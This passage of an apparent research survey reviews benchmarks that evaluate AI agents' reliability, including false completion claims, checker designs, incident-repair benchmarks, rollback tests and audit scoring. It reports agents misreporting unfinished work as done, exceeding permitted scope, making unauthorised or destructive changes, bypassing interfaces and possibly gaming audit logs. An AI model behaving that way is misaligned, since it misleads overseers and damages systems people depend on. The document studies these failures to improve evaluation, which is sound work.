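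Kumar and colleagues used 361 OSWorld tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight recent models and a smaller set of AppWorld runs by older models. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents that write code to control a robot. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and checked whether each model had received at least one line of every file.

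| Setting | Failed or incomplete runs | Share with a false claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Kumar and colleagues) | 71 | 90% |
| AppWorld (Advani) | 1,879 | 76% |
| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 774 | 53% |
| τ²-bench retail (Advani) | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench airline (Advani) | 393 | 45% |
| Robot control (*CodeActionBench*) | 20, 38 and 41 | 15%, 34% and 27% |
| τ²-bench telecom (Advani) | 442 | 3% |

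The results vary too widely to give a general rate. On τ²-bench alone, the share of failures in which the agent made a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to justify the claim in its reasoning instead of checking the records. The AppWorld figure covers only two agent designs, and only runs in which the agent reported a status. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can see whether the phone works, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain.

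Smyth and colleagues measured agents' claims about the work they had done, not the result. An agent that skipped a file but said it had read everything made a false claim even if it found every defect. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of all runs. They called 53% of incomplete reviews complete and didn't mention the gap in another 28%. Claude Fable 5 made an explicit false claim in 74% of its incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 did so in only 10%, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%.

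Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims. These rates therefore probably don't apply to short jobs.

Asking another model to read the transcript is a weak safeguard against false claims of success. Advani tested whether five models, used as judges with several prompts, could tell such claims from real successes in τ²-bench. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled the judges, as they did the web-agent judges in the previous section.

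### A second process that inspects the result

A more reliable checker inspects the environment itself. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager defines one subtask and what counts as finishing it. An executor does the subtask and writes a report. An auditor, who sees the report but not the executor's actions or reasoning, then inspects the environment with read-only tools. The manager marks work as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

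In the checkout job, the auditor could read the running service's settings, the error rate and the latest paid orders. It could not place a test order, because that would change the system. If no customer had tried to pay since the repair, the executor would have to place the test order, and the auditor would then look for it in the database.

Ma and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary harnesses, using Qwen 3.7-Plus for every role:

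| Benchmark | Tasks finished before | Tasks finished after | Change in tokens | Auditor's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (graphical and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer | 38% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens | 25% |

In an arrangement that includes an auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 finished 12 of 34 tasks from part of OSWorld 2.0, up from 7. The gain is large, but the arrangement also changes how the agent plans and gives each executor a fresh context, so the results don't show how much the auditor contributed. Using one model for every role may also cause the auditor to miss the same errors as the executor.

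Adding a check can by itself improve an agent's results. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on 13 computer-aided design tasks and counted silent failures, in which the agent produced a valid shape and claimed success but missed a requirement. Verification reduced these from 22 of 156 attempts to 4 or 5, depending on the method. In one comparison, the success rate rose from 64.1% to 77.6%, as 25 attempts changed from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail.

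*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs only after the agent has stopped. It explores the machine, turns the instruction into a list of requirements and looks for evidence on each, either through the screen or by reading files and databases. Unlike Ma and colleagues' auditor, it can consult records of the agent's actions and reasoning where these exist, but it doesn't accept the agent's own claim as proof that a requirement was met. If the evidence is inconclusive, the checker gives no verdict.

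| Benchmark | Failed runs it accepted | Failed runs a single-look model judge accepted | Successful runs it confirmed | Runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 7.7% | 15.4% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 13.9% | 27.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 5.4% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 70% |

The checker rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. On AndroidWorld it used 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a checking script that a model wrote for each task. It also failed to confirm between 12% and 40% of real successes, so people would have to review many correct results.

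Some of the checker's apparent errors are grading errors in the benchmark. Sun and colleagues report that the official OSWorld grader was wrong about roughly 18 of the 28 runs that it failed and the checker accepted. Excluding those runs would lower the checker's false acceptance rate on OSWorld from 13.9% to about 5%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false acceptance rates of 1% to 8% for its own checker, compared with 30% or more for earlier ones.

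### Two numbers to ask for

A buyer can ask a vendor how many of the runs the agent reported as complete were actually complete, and how many of the failed runs it reported as failed. The table compares Kumar and colleagues' counts with those of an invented agent that has the same success rate.

| How the run ended | OSWorld agent: passed | OSWorld agent: failed | Invented agent: passed | Invented agent: failed |
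|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed success | 267 | 64 | 280 | 20 |
| Any other ending | 23 | 7 (no reports of failure) | 10 | 51 (45 reports of failure) |
| **Total** | **290** | **71** | **290** | **71** |

For the OSWorld agent, the two measures are

$$\frac{267}{267+64} \approx 80.7\%, \qquad \frac{0}{71} = 0\%$$

and for the invented agent they are

$$\frac{280}{280+20} \approx 93.3\%, \qquad \frac{45}{71} \approx 63.4\%$$

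The OSWorld agent's 80.7% is barely above the 80.3% of all its runs that succeeded, so its claim of success gave the user almost no information. Its user would have 64 failed jobs marked as done, while the invented agent's user would have 20 and could send another 45 straight to a person. That difference could easily outweigh a few points of success rate, given the harm a missed failure can do.

An agent that reported failure every time would score 100% on the second measure, so the vendor should also say how many successful runs the agent reported as failures. The vendor should separately count runs in which the agent made no claim about its result, as *CodeActionBench* does, because a step limit can stop an agent before it reports. Six of the OSWorld agent's seven other failures ended that way.

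The vendor should give counts as well as percentages, because a good agent may have few failures to study. If an agent reports none of its 71 failed runs as failures, its true reporting rate is probably below about 5%, but if it had only ten failed runs and reported none, the rate could be as high as 28%.

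## Whether repairs are safe, lasting and reversible

Suppose the shop's checkout slows down because paid orders are piling up in the queue that feeds the warehouse. An agent empties the queue by deleting the orders. Response times recover, the alert clears and a test order goes through, but the shop has taken money for several hundred orders that the warehouse will never receive. The agent could miss this even if it checked its work carefully, because neither the error rate nor a test order would show the lost orders.

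An alert tracks one symptom, so it can clear even when the agent hasn't fixed the fault. The agent may have removed the workload that exposed the fault, restarted a program that will fail again in an hour, or switched the alert off.

### What five benchmarks accept as a repair

Fu and colleagues, who built Incident-Arena, compare how benchmarks of live systems grade repairs. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench passes it when the alert clears. Emptying the queue could satisfy both rules. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of 90 incidents, requires the fault to be gone and the system to be healthy. Its grader checks user requests, running programs and the state of the cluster instead of the alert.

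| Benchmark | What a repair must achieve | Looks for damage or changes elsewhere | Checks again after a wait or restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is running | No, or not stated | No, or not stated |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared | No, or not stated | No, or not stated |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No, or not stated | No, or not stated |
| InfraBench | The task's own checks pass, with partial credit | On some tasks | On some tasks |
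| Incident-Arena | The service is healthy under traffic, and the repair is safe and lasting | Yes | Yes |

Fu and colleagues chose the columns of their comparison, and their own benchmark does well on them. But other researchers have also found problems with relying on alerts. Clark and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that an agent can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair tasks by restarting programs in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

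*InfraBench* shows how much a check of immediate recovery can miss. It ran 18 agents three times each on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. Each kind of check covers a different mix of tasks, and the cleanup checks come from only two tasks. In one of those two, agents failed to remove a marker for an open incident in 53 of 54 attempts. This matters little if a colleague can close the incident in seconds, but other cleanup failures left wrong limits in a job scheduler.

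An agent can do damage while still investigating. In one InfraBench task, the agent must recover a database from a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying the log can make the database software discard the evidence needed for recovery. Agents from 13 of the 18 configurations made this kind of mistake at least once.

### Incident-Arena's two gates

Fu and colleagues released Incident-Arena in October 2026. Its 20 tasks run on three live applications. Thirteen use a chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software FrappeERP, and one uses Saleor, a platform for online shops. The faults include missing database permissions, full job queues and maintenance work that starts at a bad moment. The agent has an hour and narrow permissions.

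When the agent finishes, traffic continues for three minutes while an outcome gate compares response times, error rates and completed requests with those of a healthy system. A safety gate then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed, and that protected data and safeguards are intact. A run passes only if it clears both gates. Each task was released only after a reference repair passed it and an agent that did nothing failed it.

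The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 runs in total. The paper's abstract gives 64.3% for the best configuration. Elsewhere the paper gives both 65% and 60.0% for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. Across all agents and settings, 38% of runs passed:

| | Passed the safety gate | Failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
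| Passed the outcome gate | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed the outcome gate | 246 | 625 |

By these counts, a grader with only the outcome gate would have reported a 71% success rate. Nearly half of the runs that restored service were unsafe or did not last. The split is approximate because the paper's figures don't fully agree. The table implies 1,861 failures, while the analysis of causes covers 1,948. The analysis also counts 340 runs that failed only on outcome, compared with 246 in the table.

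Fu and colleagues checked the 1,948 failures against several rules in order and assigned each failure to the first rule it met. They also counted all the failures that met each rule. The approximate figures below come from the shares the paper reports for each model.

| Type of failure | First rule met | All failures that met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never reported that it had finished | 317 | 317 |
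| It changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change | About 427 | 448 |
| The planted fault or the damage from it remained | 170 | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | About 517 | 782 |
| The agent reported success while the service was still unhealthy | 466 | 756 |
| Other failed checks | About 51 | Not given |

Many agents stopped after repairing part of the problem. On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, 595 runs made only some of the changes in the reference repair. The agents declared 549 of these runs complete, but only 15 passed.

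Agents made every change in the reference repair in 1,638 runs, but 672 of those runs still failed. In about half of the 672, the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, for example because a backlog was still draining. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because of something the agent did in addition to the repair. In 145 runs, the agent moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, and in 38 it set a limit on database connections correctly but then raised it too far.

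Agents that stopped making changes after a complete repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making them. The extra changes may not have caused the lower pass rate, since an agent is more likely to keep working when the service still looks unhealthy.

The 3,000 runs measure performance on these 20 tasks fairly precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about other incidents. GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0% of its runs across all reasoning settings, with a 95% interval of 43% to 74% after accounting for the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%, with an interval of 39% to 69%, so the results don't show which model is better. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks use one application, and the types of fault differ between applications.

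Some of the safety failures may also be graded too harshly, because the checks are hidden and the instructions are brief. An agent could break a limit it had no way of knowing about. A company can avoid this problem by writing down its limits and enforcing them through permissions.

### When the diagnosis is right but the action is wrong

ITBench-AA and Cloud-OpsBench test only diagnosis. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2Act, which also tests the choice of repair. It uses 302 recorded incidents on Online Boutique, the same demonstration shop as Cloud-OpsBench. Models read the evidence, name the faulty service and the type of fault, and choose an action and its target. A plan counts as valid if it matches one that the researchers listed as correct for that incident.

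Five models given retrieved reference material named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. Even when they got both the service and the type of fault right, they chose an invalid plan 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. In about two-thirds of the invalid plans, the operation itself was wrong. For instance, restarting a service doesn't help if the fault is in DNS, the system it uses to look up other services' addresses.

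DNS faults account for 480 of the five models' 755 invalid plans, as no model produced a valid plan for any of the 96 DNS incidents. On the other incidents, about 27% of plans were invalid. The difficulty with DNS faults may be partly due to the required format, because the plans often left out the dependency to be repaired. A fixed rule that received the true diagnosis and always chose the same action for each type of fault was wrong 40.1% of the time.

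Qi and colleagues then tried one model's plans on a live system. All 146 valid plans restored the service, which supports the list of correct plans. The published results don't show how many of the 156 invalid plans would also have restored it, so the list may be too strict.

Experienced people appear to be much better than automated systems at this kind of work. Fu and colleagues cite results from DBA-Bench, a benchmark of live PostgreSQL databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated baseline repaired 17.9%. Incident-Arena reports no human score, so it isn't clear how an engineer would compare with its best agents.

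### When the instruction is vague

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to ambiguous requests, such as "restart the old screening service" when two services fit that description. It uses 69 routine jobs, like deleting old code branches or rolling back a test release, with 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared production system, but the correct action for each job stays the same. The grader compares the system before and after the run.

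Agents overstepped a limit, by changing the wrong thing or changing more than necessary, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the agent. They often took no action, and in the runs where they did act, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract presents this higher range as a share of all runs.

These averages depend on the mix of instructions, and only a quarter of the instruction versions fully identify the target. With those versions, agents that acted did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% with the vaguest descriptions of the target. Naming the exact service is therefore an easy precaution.

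Agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would do more harm. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the effects would be contained and in 64.0% when the effects would reach a shared production system. They also exceeded the allowed scope far more often on live infrastructure than on jobs such as tidying a code repository. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, 77.2% for capacity and monitoring, and at most 37.6% for the other seven kinds of work.

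The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs with the Codex harness but in only 10.5% with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier, though they didn't test this directly.

The study tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, with requests for human approval switched off, so its rates don't predict how often a stronger, supervised agent would overstep. They are still a good reason to require approval for changes to shared systems.

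### When new faults keep arriving

An agent on call may have to repair one fault while other people are changing the system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) ran agents for 90 minutes on live applications while software introduced about sixty faults during the first hour. Many of these faults come from code or configuration changes that pass basic tests, so the right repair may be to roll back a release. On average, about six faults are active at once, and the benchmark removes each one after four to twelve minutes.

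An agent earns a third of the credit for linking alerts to a fault, a third for finding its cause, and a third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for the first two stages. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

Some agents seem to have made matters worse. Failed and slow requests were at 150.5% of the no-intervention level with one method and 77.4% with the best method. Each figure averages one run on each of three applications, so chance may explain part of the difference.

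In two runs, a release pointed to a faulty version of the software, and the right repair was to roll it back quickly. Keep-agent, which combines fixed rules with a language model, did this about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. Claude Code found the affected service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It rolled the release back about two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

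Tian and colleagues deliberately made the schedule harsher than a normal hour of operations, so their results are stronger evidence about repair under heavy load than about repair during an ordinary incident. One agent fully handled none of the faults on the full schedule but 16.7% in runs with only five faults, although those runs also differed in other ways. The language-model methods used Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 per run.

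### Undoing a change

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state from before a change, and a rollback returns the system to that state. Some effects cannot be rolled back. If a shop's agent emails a customer the wrong price, the shop can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first message. The correction is an example of compensation, a new action that offsets an effect without removing it.

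A rollback can also do harm. If a shop restores last night's copy of its database, it loses this morning's orders. Restoring an old configuration removes the faulty change along with every useful change colleagues have made since. The agent needs to check what has changed since the checkpoint and undo only its own work.

In some R2Act and SRE-Marathon incidents, the correct repair is to roll back someone else's faulty change. Benchmarks can also test whether an agent undoes its own failed repair, but this is harder to test because the agent must first make a damaging change.

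SREGym offers some indirect evidence on the second kind. Stratus, an agent that undoes a failed attempt and tries again, had the highest repair rate at 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to this feature. But Claude Code, using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), came close with 75.6%. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, Stratus fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. The two agents differ in many ways, so a proper test would run Stratus with and without the undo step.

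SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon report no separate score for rollback. InfraBench plans to add a rollback check to future tasks. Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent's rollback duties should depend on how much authority it has. Their survey finds fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change configurations.

### A rollback test

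A company can test rollback by making a change fail after part of it has taken effect, so that the agent has to work out what it has already done. The tool faults in the Princeton study affected individual calls, which an agent could often just retry.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a shop asks an agent to apply a new price to 20 open orders and tell the customers. The shop tells it to leave every order at the old price if it can't update all 20. The evaluator lets the agent change 12 records, then makes the database reject further changes to the new price but still accept changes back to the old one. By then the agent has emailed one customer. It notices the failure after two minutes, restores nine records and stops five minutes later.

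| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to detect the failure | 2 minutes |
| Time to restore the earlier state | Not achieved; the agent stopped after 7 minutes |
| State left altered | 3 of 12 records (25%) |
| Irreversible effects | 1 email, with no correction sent |

Recording seven minutes as the time to restore would be misleading, because three orders still have the wrong price. A single score of 75% for the restored records would also omit the email. The evaluator should report the four results separately and compare them with the agent's account. A colleague can deal with the three orders and the email in a few minutes if the agent lists them, but nobody will know about these four problems if it reports a complete rollback.

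A good rollback undoes the agent's changes and keeps any others made during the test. If a customer cancels one of the 12 orders, for example, the rollback should restore the old price and keep the cancellation. The evaluator should therefore compare each record with the state it would have had if the agent had never touched it, which may differ from the checkpoint. This includes records the agent didn't change, because the rollback could have damaged them.

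The evaluator can repeat the test with the failure at different points, and include a case where the tool reports an error even though the update succeeded. A test mail server can catch the messages so no real customer receives them. The test should also give higher scores to agents that leave irreversible steps until last. If the agent had waited until all 20 prices were correct before sending any email, it would have had nothing to compensate for.

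The results can change whether handing over the work makes sense. By the rule in the first section, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time is worth using only if a failure costs less than three times the value of a success. Suppose a success is worth $100, a failure costs $1,000 if the agent leaves the damage in place, and it costs $50 if the agent fully undoes its changes. If the agent undoes a share *r* of its failures, the average cost of a failure is

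$$50r + 1000(1-r)$$

With no rollback, the average failure costs $1,000, above the $300 limit. If the agent undoes 80% of its failures, the average cost falls to $240 and the work is worth handing over. The agent has to undo at least 74% of its failures to break even.

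## Turning the record of a run into an audit score

An audit score is a judgement of whether the record of a run shows that the agent did the work correctly, with permission and within the rules. Suppose the agent repairs the checkout, confirms that orders go through and closes the ticket. Three months later, an auditor asks who allowed it to change the payment configuration. The auditor can't find that out from the success rate or the end state.

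### What the record has to contain

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) proves that if two cases look identical in everything a reviewer may read but require different verdicts, no reviewer can be sure of getting both right. The same applies to auditors. In Canale's example, two fictional projects have 26 Word documents that contain the same text. The status of a supplier check, recorded in a separate data file, differs between the projects and changes the correct decision from approval to rework.

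A log can have the same gap. If one agent had an engineer's approval to edit the checkout configuration and another didn't, a log of commands alone would look the same for both. These fields would let an auditor tell such runs apart:

| Auditor's question | What to log | In the checkout job |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | The requester, the agent's account, the permission or approval it used, its scope and expiry, and any refused requests | The on-call engineer's approval to edit the checkout configuration |
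| Which rule applied? | The text and version of each rule in force at the time, and which rule wins in a conflict | The rule that fraud screening must stay on |
| What evidence did the agent see? | Each tool result as the agent received it, with its source, version and time | The log lines showing failed connections |
| What changed? | Every write, with the old and new values, the tool's reply and a later reading of the system | The old address, the new one and the paid test order |
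| Is the record complete? | A run number, model and harness versions, numbered events and a note of any known gaps | Events 1 to 46, with none missing |

The later reading matters because a tool's reply may not show whether a change took effect. In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues made the first attempt at an operation, such as a refund, return an unclear status like "pending". The operation had taken effect in half the runs, but the agent saw the same reply either way. Of the 310 runs that reached this point, 235 contained neither a successful check of the affected record nor a successful related retry. Agents submitted 214 of those 235 as finished. Across all 235, they reached the goal in 52 of the 119 runs where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it hadn't.

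### One unauthorised write, scored three ways

Suppose the agent corrects the address for good reasons and orders recover, but it also changes a payment timeout that belongs to another team. An evaluator scores the result, the evidence and the authority for every write as 1 or 0, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For scores $s_j$ and weights $w_j$, the evaluator could calculate a weighted average or require every condition:

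$$\text{average} = \sum_j w_j s_j, \qquad \text{all required} = \prod_j s_j$$

| Run | Result | Evidence | Authority | Average | All required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Repair plus one unauthorised write | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent finds the cause but lacks permission and calls an engineer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Repair, but the log of writes is missing | 1 | 1 | Unknown | 0.9 to 1.0 | Unresolved |

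Good results elsewhere mask the unauthorised write in the average. The average also ranks that run far above the one in which the agent properly called for help. Changing the weights reverses this order only if authority gets more weight than the result. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

Requiring a run to meet every condition, as Incident-Arena does with its two gates, exposes the violation but not its severity. A harmless timeout change scores zero, as would deleting the orders database. The agent that called for help also scores zero, although it did nothing wrong.

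Separate scores keep all this information but don't give a buyer a way to choose between agents, and readers may look only at the column they like best. Separate averages can also hide whether the same runs succeeded and complied. If an agent finishes the job in 60% of runs and follows the rules in 60%, the share of runs in which it does both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A benchmark should publish that share as well.

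An audit should count runs with missing evidence separately. If 70 of 100 runs meet every condition, 20 fail and 10 remain unresolved, the true pass rate is between 70% and 80%. Dropping the unresolved runs would give 78%, and would inflate the score of an agent whose failed runs tend to leave poor logs.

### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in a code repository, a shop's back office and a customer database. The six kinds of rule require the agent to ask for consent, stay within permitted areas, avoid inventing data or taking unrequested actions, put company rules above user requests, resist malicious instructions and handle errors openly. The agent sees the active rules at every step.

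Their main measure, completion under policy (CuP), requires every condition. For task *t* of *T*, let $C_t$ be 1 if the agent completes it and 0 otherwise, and let $V_{t,d}$ be the number of violations in area *d*:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_d V_{t,d} = 0\right]$$

They also report a risk ratio for each area, which is the number of violations divided by the number of rules. The ratio shows which kinds of rules an agent breaks most often, but it weights all violations within an area equally.

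Three agents that all used GPT-4o completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. They therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. These agents are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

WebVoyager had the smallest gap between the two measures. It completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% within the rules, so about 80% of its completions complied. Levy and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply, so the small gap does not necessarily mean it was the safest agent.

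CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion barely changed. Part of such a fall occurs because more rules give an agent more chances to break one. An agent with an independent 95% chance of following each rule would comply fully on 95% of tasks with one rule, 77% with five and 38% with 19, which is close to the average of 18.6 rules in the benchmark's hardest group of tasks. CuP scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of rules, although a real job with 19 rules does require an agent to follow all 19.

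### Completion, constraints and evidence

Zhu and colleagues score three things separately in AGIBenchmark: whether the agent reached the goal (*G*), whether it stayed within the limits on how to reach it (*P*), and whether what it received during the run supports its report (*E*). In a code-repair task, for example, an agent whose change passes every test gets *G* = 1. It gets *P* = 0 if it tried to write to a protected file, and *E* = 0 if it never ran the tests on the version it submitted. An agent that fixes a violation afterwards still gets *P* = 0.

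The joint score is *J* = *GPE*, and the loss from requiring all three splits into two parts:

$$G - J = G(1-P) + GP(1-E)$$

The first part counts goals the agent reached by breaking a rule, and the second counts goals it reached within the rules but without enough evidence.

Fifteen open-weight models attempted 24 tasks under several conditions, for 1,080 runs in total. All three scores applied to 930 runs, and agents reached the goal in 276 of those. Among these successes, 265 met every requirement, three broke a rule and eight lacked evidence. So 4% of the successes failed the extra requirements, compared with 38% in ST-WebAgentBench. The two benchmarks use different models, tasks and rules, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents have become more compliant.

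One small model had a perfect score for constraints but reached no goals. In most of its runs, the software couldn't read the format of its tool calls, so the model did very little and had few chances to break a rule.

### OSWorld 2.0's safety audit

*OSWORLD 2.0* keeps safety out of the task score and reports it separately. On a subset of tasks, software runs checks for eight kinds of side effect:

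- exposing planted passwords or keys
- filling the disk
- damaging documents the user needs
- adding users to high-privilege groups
- leaving unexpected programs running
- bypassing the sandbox that isolates an application
- changing administrator rights
- leaving access to the screen open

The paper gives examples of failures that the task score could miss, but no pass rate for each check. In one run, the agent published a code repository that contained a secret key. In another, it saw that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

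The researchers also looked through the traces of two models on all 108 tasks for ways of forcing a task through:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted hidden application data | 16 tasks | 14 tasks |
| Bypassed the visible interface | 27 tasks | 45 tasks |
| Of these, changed the system environment | 6 tasks | 35 tasks |
| Of these, forced applications to close | 11 tasks | 12 tasks |

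Whether these actions were violations depends on what the computer's owner allows. Reading a browser's internal data may be an efficient shortcut on a test machine but a policy breach on a bank employee's computer. By contrast, one agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings, which would be hard to defend on any computer with unsaved work.

Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page also mentions a separate safety score, but its leaderboard lists only full completion, partial credit and estimated cost. Buyers therefore can't use the leaderboard to compare models' side effects.

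### Reaching the verdict again from the archive

An auditor may also need to check the grader's verdict long after the run. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents tests in which information changes while an agent is using it. In one, a booking site shows the location of a clinic session, then changes it before the agent books. An agent that relies on the old location may have been careless, but the test may also have changed the location too early or failed to deliver a promised update.

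EnvOS stores the application's events, what the model received, the agent's actions, the final booking or approval, and the agent's report. It records separately that the site sent a page and that the page reached the model, but neither record proves that the model understood the page. Code first determines whether the test ran as intended, and only then whether the agent succeeded.

Claude Opus 5's success depended heavily on the information it received. It succeeded on none of 16 bookings with no extra information, on two with a reminder and a link to the source, and on 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location. If an audit leaves out what the model received, readers could easily attribute the effects of a poor or helpful interface to the agent.

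After each run, separately written code recomputes the verdict from the archive and leaves a condition unresolved if the evidence is missing. For the clinic bookings, the code could confirm from saved records that the appointment was available, but it could not independently confirm that the appointment fitted the user's calendar. That part of the verdict rests on assumptions about how the researchers built the test. With that exception, the recomputed verdict matched the original on all 51 clinic runs that counted. However, the same team wrote both programs, and both programs read the same archive, so they could share a mistake.

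Kadu and colleagues also tested whether their checks would detect a bad archive. They gave another AI agent the rules and copies of the archives and had it design corrupted and valid records. The checks caught 25 of the 39 corrupted records, accepted 12 as clean and gave no verdict on two. Simple checks of the raw logs caught four. EnvOS also rejected three of 16 valid records. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts, so these figures aren't precise error rates, but an archive that passes could clearly still be wrong.

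### When the agent is the reviewer

In Canale's DGF-Bench, the agent reads the file on a fictional project and decides at each of five or six review stages, such as procurement, legal and security, whether the project meets written rules. Refusing a deficient project counts as success. A review passes only if the decision, findings, required actions, quoted evidence and authorisation are all correct.

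Gemini 3.8 Flash made the right decision in all 1,694 of its scored reviews and produced a fully correct record in 95.0% of them, but only 76.9% of projects had a fully correct record at every stage. GPT-5.6 Luna made the right procurement decision 96% of the time but passed only 33% of procurement reviews, mostly because of problems with its evidence.

Some of these failures were due to formatting. When Canale also accepted matching data in a different order or number format, Gemini's pass rate for whole projects rose to 95.0%. A plain program passed every review by applying the supplied rules to the supplied facts, so the benchmark doesn't show that agents do this better than ordinary software.

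A good score on DGF-Bench shows that an agent can apply written rules to a prepared file, but not that it follows rules in its own work or could find a missing event in another agent's log. In the benchmark, Gemini asked to approve projects conditionally 864 times, and the software rejected 466 of those requests. Because the software blocked them, the final reviews could still be correct. An auditor would want to see the rejected requests and find out whether Gemini was exceeding its authority or just filling in the form wrongly.

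### Objections to audit scores

**No list of rules is complete.** Only 118 of the 3,057 rules in ST-WebAgentBench concern error handling, and its security tests focus on malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input. An agent with no recorded violations may have done something nobody thought to forbid. Evaluators can reduce this problem by listing what the agent may change and treating every other change as a violation. That would catch the payment timeout without a specific rule. Evaluators would still need some specific rules to catch bad choices within the agent's permissions, such as switching off fraud screening in the same file as the address.

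Models that judge traces are unreliable on side effects, but code can answer many audit questions by comparing each write with the agent's permissions. Code is less reliable when it has to interpret language. ST-WebAgentBench checks whether an agent asked for consent by comparing its message with a template, so it could penalise a clear request that is worded differently. Evidence is harder to score than results. When a second program rescored AGIBenchmark, it initially disagreed with the first on 12 scores, 11 of which concerned evidence. The second program had misread the instructions in nine cases, and the first had been too lenient in three. People should therefore review a sample of the evidence scores and any violation that would decide whether to use the agent.

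**Agents can learn to produce records that look good.** The risk is serious if developers train agents on the audit score. The main safeguard is to have the tools write the log where the agent can't edit it. AGIBenchmark's scorer ignores the agent's own description of what it did. EnvOS runs the agent under a separate account and tests whether the agent can reach the evaluator's files. An agent could still open the right log to satisfy the evidence check without using what it read. Altered incidents, like the second version of the checkout failure, can expose this. Evaluators can publish the rules but keep those incidents secret so that agents can't memorise the test.

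**Detailed logs cost money to store and can contain private information, which is usually the bigger problem.** If each of the 318 steps in Claude Opus 4.7's average OSWorld 2.0 run produced a half-megabyte screenshot, the run would take up about 160 MB, and storing it would cost very little compared with the $36 cost of the run. But the screenshots might show customers' names, addresses and orders, and a log of tool results could contain passwords.

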